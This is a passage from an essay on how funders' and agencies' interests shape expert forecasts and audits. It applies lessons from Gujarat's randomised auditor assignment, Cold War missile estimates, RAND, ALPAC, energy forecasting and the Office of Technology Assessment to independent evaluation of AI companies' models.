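But Gujarat had hundreds of factories and, in the first year, 42 audit firms. If there were five AI companies and three qualified evaluators, each company would get the same evaluator about once every three rounds, so both would have reason to stay on good terms. Luck would also matter more, because one careless evaluator could get the most dangerous model, while one careless auditor among hundreds of factories hardly affects the average. Assigning two evaluators to each model would help, if there were enough of them.

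Duflo and colleagues note that auditors in a concentrated market may guard their reputations more carefully, but that recent American experience shows concern for reputation is not enough without oversight. They also suggest assignments longer than a year where auditors need time to learn a client's business. Evaluators of complex AI systems probably need longer assignments too, though these would give them more time to form loyalties.

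If evaluators were paid from a common pool instead of by the company they evaluate, the company would still control access to its model. Even METR, which takes no company money, depends on companies for access. Gujarat's factories had to submit an audit or risk closure, and AI companies would need a similar duty to admit the evaluator assigned to them. The experiment also did not test who should fund the pool, because the researchers raised the money themselves. *A scientist's take on scientific evidence in the courtroom* argues that the money for impartial experts must come from a source with no stake in the outcome, and courts cannot currently afford the expense. A compulsory levy on AI companies might come close to meeting that condition if the companies had no say in how the money was spent.

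Back-checks would expose invented or careless results in AI tests that a second team can rerun, such as a simulated cyberattack, but they could not show that the simulation measures the real danger.

Accuracy bonuses would be the hardest part of the Gujarat experiment to copy. There, they rewarded auditors for matching a physical measurement. If the only check on a risk estimate is another evaluator's estimate, a bonus for matching it rewards guessing what the other evaluator will say. Prendergast's model describes the same "yes men" problem between a worker and a boss.

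The Gujarat reform also didn't change what auditors measured, because regulations already listed the pollutants. An AI company that picks the tests could still get a flattering report from a randomly assigned evaluator whose pay doesn't depend on a favorable result, much as the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model wins convictions by choosing the investigation. To prevent this, someone other than the company would have to choose the tests.

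Using AI models as assessors could ease the shortage of evaluators, but they have biases too. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) cites evidence that models acting as judges prefer answers from related models, such as those in the same family, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Naming the client could also bias them. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) examines the related risk that a model told to act as, for example, a defence attorney will leave out inconvenient facts when summarising a case. Unlike a defence attorney, however, an evaluator is supposed to be impartial. A closer test would repeatedly ask a model for an impartial assessment of the same safety evidence, changing only the name of the organisation that commissioned the assessment.

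## Intelligence estimates and the interests of the agencies behind them

A National Intelligence Estimate is a joint report by the US intelligence agencies on a foreign development, often with a forecast of how it will unfold. In Cold War estimates, unlike in the experiments on experts and auditors, professionals forecast a danger while their employers' budgets depended on the answer. The US government has since declassified many of these estimates.

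In the 1950s the agencies sent their evidence and views to an Office of National Estimates, headed by the analyst Sherman Kent. The office drafted each estimate, and a board of agency heads approved it. An agency that disagreed could record its own view in a footnote. Today the National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts, drafts the estimates, and agencies can still record dissents.

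Under government rules at the time, the Army, Navy and Air Force were responsible for most analysis of Soviet forces, and they also competed for one defence budget. A large Soviet force of bombers and missiles strengthened the Air Force's case for a large force of its own, while a small one left more money for the Army and Navy.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched the first satellite. In November an American estimate forecast that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962. The United States planned to have 65 by 1961. Democrats accused President Eisenhower of letting a "missile gap" open, and the charge became an issue in the 1960 election.

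By August 1960, the agencies no longer agreed on the number. That month's estimate, NIE 11-8-60, contained 36 dissenting footnotes, according to a CIA history reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*.

| Soviet ICBMs | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force forecast | About 200 | 700 |
| CIA forecast | Between the other two | 400 |
| Army and Navy forecast | About 50 | 200 |
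| Launchers that existed, by later analysis | 4 | 91 |

Few outsiders knew how much the agencies' estimates differed. Senators who attacked Eisenhower had mostly heard the Air Force's figures, as had the RAND Corporation, an Air Force research contractor. One of the senators' informants was Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made America's Atlas missile. In 1958 he told the CIA's director that the agency was missing Soviet missile tests. The CIA knew of six, and several agencies checked and found no more. Lanphier objected that six tests could not support the forecast of 100 Soviet missiles by 1959 or 1960, because Convair needed at least 20 tests before it considered a missile ready. He was right that the two figures were inconsistent, but the error was in the forecast.

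American satellites settled the question. The first successful mission, in August 1960, brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 earlier U-2 spy plane flights. A Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, also told the CIA that the Soviet missile force was mostly a bluff. In September 1961 a new estimate put the force at 10 to 25 launchers, which was still too high. The United States had probably been ahead since 1959.

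The forecasts for mid-1961 allow a rough split of the error into a part that every agency shared and a part that fits the services' budget interests. The Army and Navy had the lowest forecast, 50 missiles, but only four launchers existed, so every agency overestimated by at least 46. The Air Force forecast 200, and the additional 150 fit the services' budget interests. Those 150 make up most of the Air Force's error when it is counted in missiles. The shared error was larger in proportion, because the lowest forecast was about 12 times the actual number, while the Air Force's was four times the lowest.

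The budget-related part of the differences between the forecasts still mattered more to policy. The Air Force's forecast implied that the Soviets could destroy most American bomber bases in a surprise attack by mid-1961, and the CIA's implied that they could do so late that year. The Army and Navy's forecast implied that the Soviets could devastate cities but not destroy the bombers that would retaliate.

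This split may exaggerate the Air Force's slant, because the Army and Navy had their own reasons to estimate low. An analyst with no budget to defend might have expected more than 50 missiles from the same evidence, in which case more of the error was shared.

### The bomber gap

Much of the shared error came from an earlier mistake about bombers. At a Moscow air show in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 Bison bombers, and Air Force analysts assumed about twice as many existed. The 1956 estimate forecast that within four or five years the Soviets would have up to 500 bombers able to reach America. Analysts already believed the Soviets wanted to be able to destroy America's bombers and cities, which would take about 500 aircraft, so the forecast seemed to confirm their view.

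The CIA had no authority to analyse Soviet forces, but it could estimate what the Soviets spent on them. Its economists, led by Edward Proctor, used that authority to obtain photographs of Soviet bombers. The tail numbers ran from 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, which meant the factory was building bombers in batches of five. The Air Force had assumed batches of ten, so there were only about half as many bombers as estimated.

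The Air Force replied that the sample was too small. But if each batch had really contained ten bombers, half the bombers would have had a last digit of 5 or more. The chance that ten different bombers, photographed without bias, would all have lower last digits is less than one in a thousand.

The agencies dropped the bomber forecast only after the Soviet launches of 1957. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, Air Force analysts then essentially replaced "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the number 500. The CIA's economists had won the argument about bombers, but they never doubted that the Soviets wanted a force able to cripple America. That belief did not come from an interest in missile budgets, and it made it seem that any missiles analysts could not find were hidden. Intelligence officers at the Air Force's Strategic Air Command argued that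 the Soviets were hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries.

### How much the budgets explain

Budgets do not seem to explain all the differences. The State Department had no missiles to buy, but its analysts still favoured high figures. In 1960 they chose a range between the CIA's and the Air Force's, and in June 1961 they put the current Soviet force at 75 to 125, when the main estimate was 50 to 100. The Navy's low figures may also have had another cause. Keith Brewer, who ran its intelligence office, had worked on the American atomic bomb and, Kaplan writes, could not believe that the Soviets had the skill to match it.

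The budget explanation better accounts for how the agencies responded to new evidence. In June 1961 the Army and Navy cut their estimate of the current force to "a few", while the Air Force estimated "at least 120". By September every agency except the Air Force had accepted the new, lower estimate. Sincere analysts can also be slow to change their minds, but the Air Force, which held out longest, had the most to lose.

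In the CIA's own review, written in November 1968, Howard Stoertz blamed the error in the missile estimates on a lack of evidence. The agency's historians filed the review as *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970). American intelligence could monitor missile tests but not factories or most possible launch sites, so finding no missiles proved little. Stoertz had worked in the office that drafted the estimates, which gave him a reason to prefer this explanation. But Sherman Kent had given much the same explanation in a note dictated in February 1961, before the error came to light. Kent wrote that the evidence was so poor that his office would have preferred to give no numbers. It gave them because the threat was too important to leave out, and Stoertz added that defence planners were pressing for them.

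Forecasters of AI catastrophe are in a similar position, since their clients most want a number where there is the least evidence for one. But a lack of evidence does not explain why the services' errors matched their budget interests. Lack of evidence and budget interests explain the errors better together, because analysts with so little to contradict them could choose the assumptions that suited their service.

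British analysts estimated the Soviet ICBM force more accurately than the Americans did, from very similar and perhaps the same raw intelligence. Britain was not building ICBMs, and having no American budget to defend may have helped its analysts. But the comparison only partly supports the budget explanation, because for most of the period the British did poorly on shorter-range missiles, the kind that could reach Britain. A historian who compared the two countries' estimates attributes the results to different assumptions and to a degree of conservatism on both sides.

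### Team B

In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, let teams of outsiders analyse the same secret evidence as the agency's analysts. The Harvard historian Richard Pipes led the best-known team, usually called Team B, which examined Soviet strategic aims. Its organisers deliberately chose people who took a darker view of the Soviet Union than the official estimates did.

Team B accused the official analysts of counting weapons while neglecting Soviet intentions, and of assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. The complaint had some basis, since the agencies had overestimated Soviet ICBMs until 1961 and then underestimated how many the Soviets would build later in the 1960s.

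Many of Team B's own conclusions were worse. It suggested that the Soviets might have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had roughly half that. When it found no sign of a new Soviet method for detecting submarines, it took this as a hint that the Soviets might already be using one secretly. Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA analyst of Soviet forces, concluded after the records were opened that virtually all of the team's criticisms had been wrong, and that its corrections always made the danger look larger.

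The choice of Team B's members made a frightening answer likely, so nobody needed to press them for one. Proctor's economists also challenged the official view, but they brought new evidence, while Team B reinterpreted evidence the agencies already had.

### The Iraq estimate

According to the October 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq, the country had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the American invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau had dissented on the nuclear programme. The Energy Department, which employs experts on uranium enrichment, had doubted that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes for enrichment.

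The estimate helped President Bush's case for war, and investigators have disagreed about whether his administration's wishes shaped it. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in 2004 that it found no evidence that officials had pressed analysts to change their judgements on Iraq's weapons. A presidential commission agreed the following year, but added that analysts had worked in an atmosphere that did not encourage doubt. Paul Pillar, who oversaw the agencies' analysis of the Middle East, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2006 that analysts had known which conclusions would be welcome. He also described officials repeatedly asking for more material on links between Iraq and al-Qaeda, which would have directed analysts' attention to that subject even if every answer was honest.

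The political scientist Robert Jervis doubted that pressure was the main cause, because intelligence services in countries that opposed the war also believed that Iraq had such weapons. CIA analysts also largely resisted pressure where it was heaviest, on Iraq's supposed alliance with al-Qaeda. These are good reasons to think that the analysts would have believed in the weapons without pressure, but weaker reasons to think that they would have been as confident. The political scientist Joshua Rovner points out that the judgements became more certain during 2002, as the administration made its case for war. False reports from a defector known as Curveball may account for part of that change.

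### Direct and indirect politicization

An intelligence estimate is politicized when the interests or wishes of those it serves shape it. *Fixing the Facts* (Rovner, 2011) distinguishes direct from indirect politicization. In the direct form, leaders either pressure analysts to change a conclusion, or replace them with more compliant people. In the indirect form, leaders signal which answers they would welcome, and analysts adjust without an order. Rovner expects both when leaders have publicly committed themselves to a disputed policy, because support from supposedly neutral analysts helps them win the argument.

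Indirect politicization is hard to disprove because tacit signals leave few documents. But analysts who agree with a president may have read the same evidence in the same way. Leaders also need to be able to challenge weak estimates, so not every sceptical question should count as a signal. The best test is to compare an agency's conclusions before and after a leader commits to a policy, and check whether new evidence explains the difference.

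Pressure on an intelligence estimate can also come from the interests of the agency that makes it, rather than from political leaders. The Air Force's high forecasts of Soviet missile numbers served its own interests and embarrassed President Eisenhower, who doubted the missile gap. AI companies that assess their own models are closer to this case than to the Iraq case.

### The National Intelligence Council since 2025

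Critics see examples of both kinds of politicization in the second Trump administration, which says it is removing politics from intelligence. In February 2025 the National Intelligence Council concluded that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the criminal gang Tren de Aragua. In March President Trump invoked a wartime law to deport alleged members of the gang, and the legal case depended on a link between the gang and that government.

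Joe Kent, acting chief of staff to the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, then told the council to rethink its assessment. In a leaked email he asked for rewriting "so this document is not used against the DNI or POTUS", meaning Gabbard and Trump. CSIS's *What's Normal—and What's Not—About ODNI's Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment* offers an innocent explanation, that Kent wanted the council to consider new interviews with detained migrants. That could explain why he asked for an update, but not the reason he gave in the email. Gabbard's office called the press report on the emails false.

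The council kept its main conclusion in April. The FBI agreed that the Venezuelan government did not control the gang, but dissented in part, saying that some Venezuelan officials were helping gang members reach the United States. The FBI may have had reasons other than politics for dissenting, since it had helped conduct the interviews and, as CSIS notes, agencies tend to overvalue intelligence they collected themselves.

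In May, a week after the assessment became public, Gabbard dismissed the council's acting chair, Mike Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. The administration had earlier pressed for a different answer and failed to get one. Gabbard's office said that the two opposed Trump and that she was ending the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence, but it gave no examples (Klepper, 2025, *Gabbard fires 2 top intelligence officials, changes who preps Trump's daily brief*). Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, replied that without evidence the staff could only conclude that their jobs depended on agreeing with the president.

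In August Gabbard closed the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote the council's *Global Trends* reports. The series began in 1997 and looked 15 to 20 years ahead. *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*, a column carried by QOSHE, notes that earlier editions had raised the possibility of a global pandemic. Gabbard also cancelled the edition the group had already drafted. Her office, ODNI, gives two reasons in its *Fact Sheet*: the draft broke professional standards of analysis, and it pushed political aims at odds with every one of Trump's national security priorities.

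Breaking the standards would be a good reason to reject a draft, but outsiders cannot check that charge without reading the draft. Conflicting with a president's priorities does not make a forecast flawed, since part of its purpose is to warn a government about dangers it has neglected. The office itself gave politics as its reason for closing this group. Saving money could be another explanation, since the closure was part of a reorganisation that would cut the office from nearly 2,000 staff to about 1,300, according to Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025).

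Evidence of indirect politicization since then is mostly anonymous. The Jerusalem Post's *US intelligence sharing on Iran, global threats slowing down under Donald Trump* reports that two former officials and a current one told Reuters that some analysts now avoid contradicting the White House for fear of retaliation. The officials did not say on which subjects. Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence* (2026) quotes a report in The Atlantic that the number of CIA employees worried about political influence on analysis has risen significantly in a yearly internal survey. The survey is voluntary and unpublished, and the number of respondents is unclear.

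Joint assessments have also become rarer. Banco and Landay (2026) report in *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* that the CIA stopped co-writing them with the council in 2025, during a feud with Gabbard's office, and has resumed co-writing only some since she resigned in June 2026. A rivalry between agencies can therefore reduce the number of forecasts even if nobody objects to their content.

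### Safeguards

After the failures over Iraq and the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American agencies adopted common analytic standards. Analysts must explain how good their sources are, state their uncertainty, consider alternatives and stay independent of political considerations. The assessment of Tren de Aragua did much of this. It explained over half a page why most agencies distrusted the migrants' accounts and listed developments that would change its conclusion.

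However, someone has to judge whether a report meets the standards. Gabbard's office cited them when it rejected *Global Trends*, and in 2026 the CIA withdrew several older reports, including one on contraceptive shortages during the pandemic, saying they fell short of its standards of impartiality. The withdrawals may have been justified, but the agency's own leaders decided whether the reports met the standards. *Better Together* (Marcoci et al., 2019) found that one person's ratings of a report against the American standards were unreliable, but that combining several people's ratings made them considerably more reliable. An independent panel would therefore be a better judge than a single official.

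Recorded dissent preserved the most accurate views in both the 1960 missile estimate and the Iraq estimate, but it did not make anyone act on them. The dissents on Iraq were secret, and the government left them out of the version it published in 2002. Dissent is most useful when it reaches everyone who sees the main conclusion. A range of views also lets readers pick the number they want, and the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* warns that politicians can emphasise the highest or lowest figure in an honest range.

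Competing teams have a mixed record, as Proctor's economists and Team B show. A second team is more likely to help if it has its own evidence and its members were not chosen for their conclusions.

Scored forecasting tournaments go further by rewarding accuracy directly. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funder, paid rival university teams to put probabilities on several hundred questions about world events. The usual measure was the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 10% forecast scores 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't.

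On average, forecasters get their best Brier score by reporting what they believe. If a forecaster correctly thinks an event has a 10% chance but reports 2% to please a client, the expected score worsens from 0.090 to 0.0964. Scoring forecasts this way removes the reward for guessing the client's opinion in Prendergast's model of "yes men". But the penalty is so small that it would take a great many questions to distinguish this distortion from bad luck, and the client's goodwill could easily be worth more to the forecaster than the lost accuracy.

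The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. It randomly assigned volunteers to different conditions and found that brief training in probability and working in teams both improved accuracy. In a 2014 study, David Mandel and Alan Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports and found them generally accurate and, if anything, too cautious. Neither study tested whether scoring forecasts for accuracy keeps forecasters from favoring the answer their employer wants.

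Tournaments also need questions with clear, early answers, and most of IARPA's questions closed within about a year. The missile forecasts would have been hard to score before the satellites flew, and a *Global Trends* report takes 15 years or more to check. Whoever runs the tournament chooses the questions, so scoring can reduce a results effect without reducing an agenda effect. In August 2025 ODNI announced that Gabbard had told IARPA to invest in near-term problems rather than "long-term concepts that may or may not be relevant".

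## Forecasts made under contract in defence, computing and energy

The Cold War agencies that estimated Soviet missile numbers were forecasting for their own government, but governments and companies also buy forecasts from outsiders. A research contract fixes the question in a statement of work, whereas a grant usually leaves it to the researcher. An official at the client follows the project, the money lasts for a fixed term, and the client can usually decide who reads the report.

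*Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (1954), by Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, has a typical opening page. It gives the US Air Force contract number and the directorate that monitored the work, and has a disclaimer that the conclusions are not official Air Force opinion.

A contract can give the client all four routes of influence. The client sets the question in the statement of work and chooses the people when it picks a contractor. It can influence the answer by hinting that it may not renew the contract, and it can control release by classifying the report or withholding it.

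### RAND and the US Air Force

The RAND Corporation, which produced the study of air bases, began in 1946 as a project inside Douglas Aircraft. General Henry Arnold pledged it $10m left over from the wartime research budget, enough for it to work for several years without pressure to show early results, according to American Heritage's *Scientists At War*. In 1948 it became a separate nonprofit, partly because an aircraft maker that also advised the Air Force had an obvious conflict of interest.

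RAND's contract with the Air Force was unusually broad. It promised "independent objective analyses" (quoted in Hounshell, 1997, *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962*), and RAND chose most of its own topics. But the subject was air warfare, and the aim was to recommend "preferred" methods to the Air Force. A RAND speaker explained in a mid-1950s talk that both sides took "preferred" to mean whatever did a given job at the lowest cost. The statement of work did not call for RAND to study whether the Navy could do the job better.

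The same speaker said that when the Air Force listed long-range problems for RAND to study, RAND was already working on most of them or planning to. He took this as a sign of shared understanding, but RAND's researchers may also have learned to anticipate what their client wanted. The Air Force also persuaded RAND to set up a logistics programme, although RAND had said it had almost no competence in the field and suggested another organisation.

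A funder can ask a question out of self-interest and still get a good answer. The Air Force commissioned RAND's first study, on whether a satellite was feasible, because it feared that the Navy would take the lead in space. RAND concluded in 1946 that existing technology was good enough to build one, 11 years before the Soviet Union launched the first satellite.

RAND also gave the Air Force answers it disliked. An early study compared more than 400,000 combinations of bombers and bombs and favoured large numbers of cheap, old-fashioned aircraft. Air Force officers, most of them pilots who wanted a much more advanced bomber, hated the study. But it also ignored how little material the United States had for making atomic bombs, and Hounshell calls it a debacle.

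In 1951 the Air Force asked RAND where to put new overseas bases for its bombers. It expected a plan that would make the most of an American first strike, according to RAND's *Project AIR FORCE 1946-1996* (1996). Albert Wohlstetter's team also estimated how many bombers a Soviet attack would destroy on the ground. It recommended a force that could survive such an attack and strike back, with better-protected bases and more bombers kept in the United States. Many officers opposed this, but the Air Force later accepted much of the argument. The study is good evidence that RAND could resist pressure over an answer, but weaker evidence that it chose its questions independently, because the Air Force would own the tankers and protected bases that the plan required.

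The Air Force could also delay a report. In the late 1950s, RAND studied limited nuclear war through an imagined conflict in Iran, while officials concentrated on all-out war between the superpowers. The Air Staff held back the results but eventually distributed them.

Some ideas may never have reached the Air Force. Carl Builder, a RAND analyst, wrote in the same anniversary volume that researchers with radical ideas had to get past sceptical colleagues and "a nervous management" before they could argue with the Air Force. The volume celebrates RAND's independence, so it probably over-represents stories in which a brave researcher turned out to be right.

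RAND had considerable bargaining power by 1962. Congress wanted the Air Force to spend less on consultants, and the Air Force secretary tried to restrict RAND. RAND's president replied that the Air Force could either give RAND what it wanted or close it immediately. The secretary's deputy, who complained of having "a gun at our head", agreed to keep the old terms. RAND then did more work for the Office of the Secretary of Defense, which often contradicted the Air Force's views. This gave RAND a second client but alienated the Air Force, which built up its own analysts.

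RAND's position may also have influenced economic theory. Kenneth Arrow's paper on why markets spend too little on producing knowledge came out of a RAND project. Hounshell argues that it owed less to the project's case studies than to the alarm over Soviet satellites, during which American scientists were calling for more government money. Arrow's argument can still be correct, but it suited both its funders and its researchers.

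### The Delphi method and early futures research

In the 1950s, RAND researchers invented the Delphi method, still a common way of polling experts, to address a military problem, according to OTexts' *The Delphi method*. Researchers using it question experts separately, show them a summary of everyone's answers, and let them revise their own over several rounds. In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, Dalkey and Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American arms production by a set amount. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. By the end, after some corrections, the highest answer was about twice the lowest.

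Experts can converge on a shared mistake, so their agreement doesn't show that they are right. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) reports later tests of the method on students, using factual questions with known answers. The Air Force paid for this work too. Anonymous feedback usually made the group more accurate, while face-to-face discussion usually made it less so. But these results don't show that Delphi works on questions about the distant future, where the experts may all lack the same information.

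In 1964 RAND asked 82 experts about the future, including when computers might become the most significant form of intelligence. Philanthropies have recently commissioned AI forecasts on similar questions. RAND's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020) reports that many of the predictions, such as artificial organs, came true. *The Great Future Debate and the Struggle for the World* (Andersson, 2012) reports that a quarter of the experts thought nuclear war highly probable. Critics objected that Delphi, RAND's survey method, estimated the probability of such a war without asking what kind of future people wanted.

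The critics Johan Galtung and Robert Jungk wrote in 1969 that governments, armed forces and large companies had ordered and financed at least four fifths of futures research. They were campaigning for a more democratic alternative, and the figure seems to be a rough estimate.

Philanthropies had aims of their own. In the early 1960s the Ford Foundation funded the French political thinker Bertrand de Jouvenel to study the future of democracy, as a liberal alternative to Marxist planning in poorer countries. De Jouvenel became more interested in the philosophy of prediction, and foundation staff complained that he had strayed from the goal. The foundation did not renew the grant when it expired in 1967. That looks like a penalty for changing the question, but Andersson also cites a suggestion that American interest in France had declined after de Gaulle pulled back from NATO in 1966. One of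 the complaints dates from 1962, so the foundation tolerated the change of subject for years.

### Machine translation and AI

In the 1950s the US military and the CIA funded research on translating Russian by computer so that they could read Soviet science quickly. In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program on a few dozen carefully chosen sentences. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown work, predicted that machine translation might be in practical use in important fields within three to five years. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two early AI researchers at RAND, forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the champion in a match in 1997. These researchers had reason to be optimistic in public because their work depended on continued funding, but they may also have believed their forecasts.

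By 1964 the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA were paying for machine translation and wanted to know whether to continue. They asked the National Academy of Sciences, which set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). The committee reported in 1966 that the government had plenty of human translators, and that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. It saw "no immediate or predictable prospect" of useful machine translation, and recommended paying for basic research on language and for tools to help human translators.

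American funding for machine translation collapsed, and most projects closed. The committee may have sped up cuts already under way, because the CIA had stopped supporting the Georgetown project in 1963. Its members were not simply hostile to the field. One of them, David Hays, had led RAND's work on machine translation.

The funders' influence on the question is clearer. ALPAC mainly considered the needs of American agencies, which wanted English versions of Russian scientific papers. Canada, which has two official languages, went on to develop a system that began translating weather forecasts in the 1970s. The European Commission also adopted machine translation in that decade. ALPAC's judgement was reasonable for the technology and customers it examined, but other customers had good reasons to keep paying for machine translation.

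Britain's Science Research Council, which funded academic science, asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician who did not work on AI, to review the field. His 1973 report supported research on industrial automation and on computer models of the brain. He was much more sceptical of work meant to connect the two, such as general-purpose robots, partly because of the "combinatorial explosion". If a program has ten choices at each step, there are 10 billion possible sequences after ten steps, so a method that solves a toy problem may be useless on a real one.

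The council published replies from AI researchers alongside the report. Support for AI in British universities then fell sharply. The historian Jon Agar argued in 2020 that the council had steered the apparently independent review at the start, and that the criticisms also reflected Lighthill's lifelong belief that good research stays close to practical problems. Choosing Lighthill therefore made some conclusions more likely, even if nobody pressed him to change the report.

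In 1983 the British government resumed large-scale funding of AI through the Alvey Programme, after Japan had announced an ambitious computing project. The government now feared falling behind Japan, but there was also new evidence that AI could be useful, because programs that imitated specialists' reasoning had begun to find commercial uses.

Funders had more power over early AI because there were so few of them. Hounshell cites an estimate that the Air Force and the Defense Department's research agency supplied 75% of American AI funding between 1954 and 1964. They could bypass the usual peer review and build up a handful of centres, so a change of mind at one agency could affect most of the field.

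### Energy demand

An energy company that wants to build power stations benefits from a forecast of high demand, and it can get one by choosing the assumptions. A simple forecast multiplies expected economic growth by an elasticity, the percentage by which electricity use rises when the economy grows by 1%. If the economy grows by 3.5% a year and the elasticity is 2, electricity use almost quadruples in 20 years. If the elasticity is 1, it only doubles. Both forecasts may use the same data on past consumption and correct arithmetic.

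*The Politics of Energy Forecasting* (1987) collects case studies from Canada, Denmark, France, West Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Britain and the United States. Baumgartner and Midttun concluded that economic interests, ideology and political needs influenced forecasters' assumptions, as did scientific practice, and that the resulting decisions often favoured particular interests.

EDF, France's state electricity monopoly, produced the demand forecasts that the national planning bureau used. Aykut argues in *Reassembling Energy Policy* that these forecasts helped unite officials and industry behind a faster nuclear programme in 1974. The wish to depend less on imported oil, the usual explanation, led to so many reactors only because planners also expected electricity demand to grow a great deal. EDF's directors sincerely believed that what was best for the company was best for France,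 and engineers from the same elite corps held senior posts in both the company and the ministries.

EDF also promoted electric heating, which raised demand towards its forecasts. A forecaster who can influence the outcome may look accurate even if the assumptions were poor.

The type of model also affects which options a forecast considers. A model that starts from economic growth and prices has no obvious place for better insulation. From the 1970s, civil society groups built models that started from the ways people use energy, which made it possible to compare saving energy with producing more of it. The groups had their own political aims, but they also drew attention to an option that the established forecasts had largely left out.

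Forecasts of energy demand have often been too high, an error that suited energy suppliers. Most forecasts made between 1950 and 1980 overestimated American energy use in 2000, largely because forecasters did not foresee how much more efficient the economy would become after the oil shocks of the 1970s. *Long term load forecasting accuracy in electric utility integrated resource planning* (2018) examined forecasts that 12 electric utilities in the western United States made in the mid-2000s. Most had overestimated the growth of both total consumption and peak demand, mainly because they expected too much economic growth.

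American utilities can often earn a regulated return on the power plants they build, so they have a reason to overestimate demand. Their forecasts can be too high for other reasons. Few forecasters of any kind foresaw the recession that began in late 2007, and a planner may prefer to err on the high side because blackouts are worse than spare capacity. Comparing forecasts with outcomes shows whether they were too high or too low, but separating these causes would require forecasts of the same demand by people with no financial interest in new plants.

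### The Limits to Growth

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) seems to have contradicted its funder's commercial interest. The Club of Rome, an international group of businesspeople, scientists and officials, commissioned the study from a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the Volkswagen Foundation paid for it. The team built a computer model linking population, food, industry, pollution and natural resources. The model projected that, if existing trends continued, growth would last until resources ran short, and industry and population would then collapse before 2100. The team recommended halting the growth of population and industrial capital, which would be bad for a carmaker's business.

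The West German government and the state of Lower Saxony, not the carmaker, had set up the foundation in 1961, when they sold most of Volkswagen to the public. Part of its income came from dividends on the shares they kept, so it had some stake in car sales, but the company did not direct its grants. The case shows that a funder's name is a poor guide to its interests. It offers little evidence of what the company itself would have done with an unwelcome result.

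The foundation had more influence through its choice of method. It turned down an earlier, vaguer proposal from the Club of Rome and funded the project once the MIT engineer Jay Forrester had offered a computer model. Critics at Sussex University argued in 1973 that the model predicted collapse because of its assumptions, and that allowing for steady technical progress could prevent it. The physicist Graham Turner found in 2008 that three decades of data had roughly followed the model's standard forecast. But that forecast showed growth in those decades, so the match does not confirm the later collapse.

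In 1975 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries whose founding treaty commits it to economic growth, began its own project on the long-term future. Andersson (2019), in *The future of the Western world*, describes the project's purpose as using the new tools of futures research to develop strategies for an interdependent world. The project's final report, in 1979, found no insurmountable physical limits to growth over the next half-century. One could have predicted that conclusion from the OECD's commitment to growth, but also from the view of many economists that rising prices lead people to use scarce resources more carefully and find substitutes.

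### The Office of Technology Assessment

A funder can also stop a line of research by closing the organisation that does it. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to advise it on the effects of new technology. A board with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats oversaw the office, and congressional committees requested most of its studies. This protected the office from control by one party, but a new Republican majority in Congress was still able to remove its funding. The office closed in September 1995, after producing about 750 reports.

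Supporters of the closure said that Congress should cut its own spending, and that the office was slow and duplicated work done elsewhere. Some Republicans also remembered its sceptical work on President Reagan's plan for missile defence in space. The office cost about $22m a year, so the saving was small, but Congress also made deep cuts to its much larger auditing agency, which suggests that it did want to save money. It is unclear from the record how much the missile defence work mattered. With the closure, Congress lost its main source of long studies on technology, including studies of uncontroversial subjects.

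### What the archives leave out

Historians know that some Air Force officers hated a study because those officers left complaints about it. If a contractor guesses what the client wants and provides it, the client has no reason to complain. Suppose that of 100 contracted forecasts, 10 displease the client, 60 are honest and happen to suit it, and 30 suit it because the forecaster softened them. A historian who studies only the disputes will find 10 independent contractors and miss all 30 softened forecasts.

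Fame and uneven access to records also affect which cases get studied. Hounshell complains that historians have judged RAND largely by its study of air bases, which he compares to describing an elephant from its tail. When Andersson wrote in 2012, key archives on early futures research were closed, and some important documents had turned up in garages and storage rooms.

These cases can prove that funders can influence forecasts and show how they do it, but they cannot show how often it happens. To measure that, researchers would have to collect every forecast of the same quantity, including the dull ones, and compare those by forecasters whose funder had a stake in the answer with those by forecasters whose funder did not.

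## Sponsored and independent studies compared in medicine, transport and climate

Medical researchers have come closest to making such a comparison, because drug trials are numerous and similar, and their reports usually name the funder. The researchers group trials of similar products by funder and compare how many in each group favour the product. They have published hundreds of these comparisons since the mid-1990s, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

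Murrie randomly assigned forensic psychologists to a side, but scientists and companies choose each other. Differences between the results of industry-funded and independent trials can therefore have causes other than funding.

### How honest studies can differ by funder

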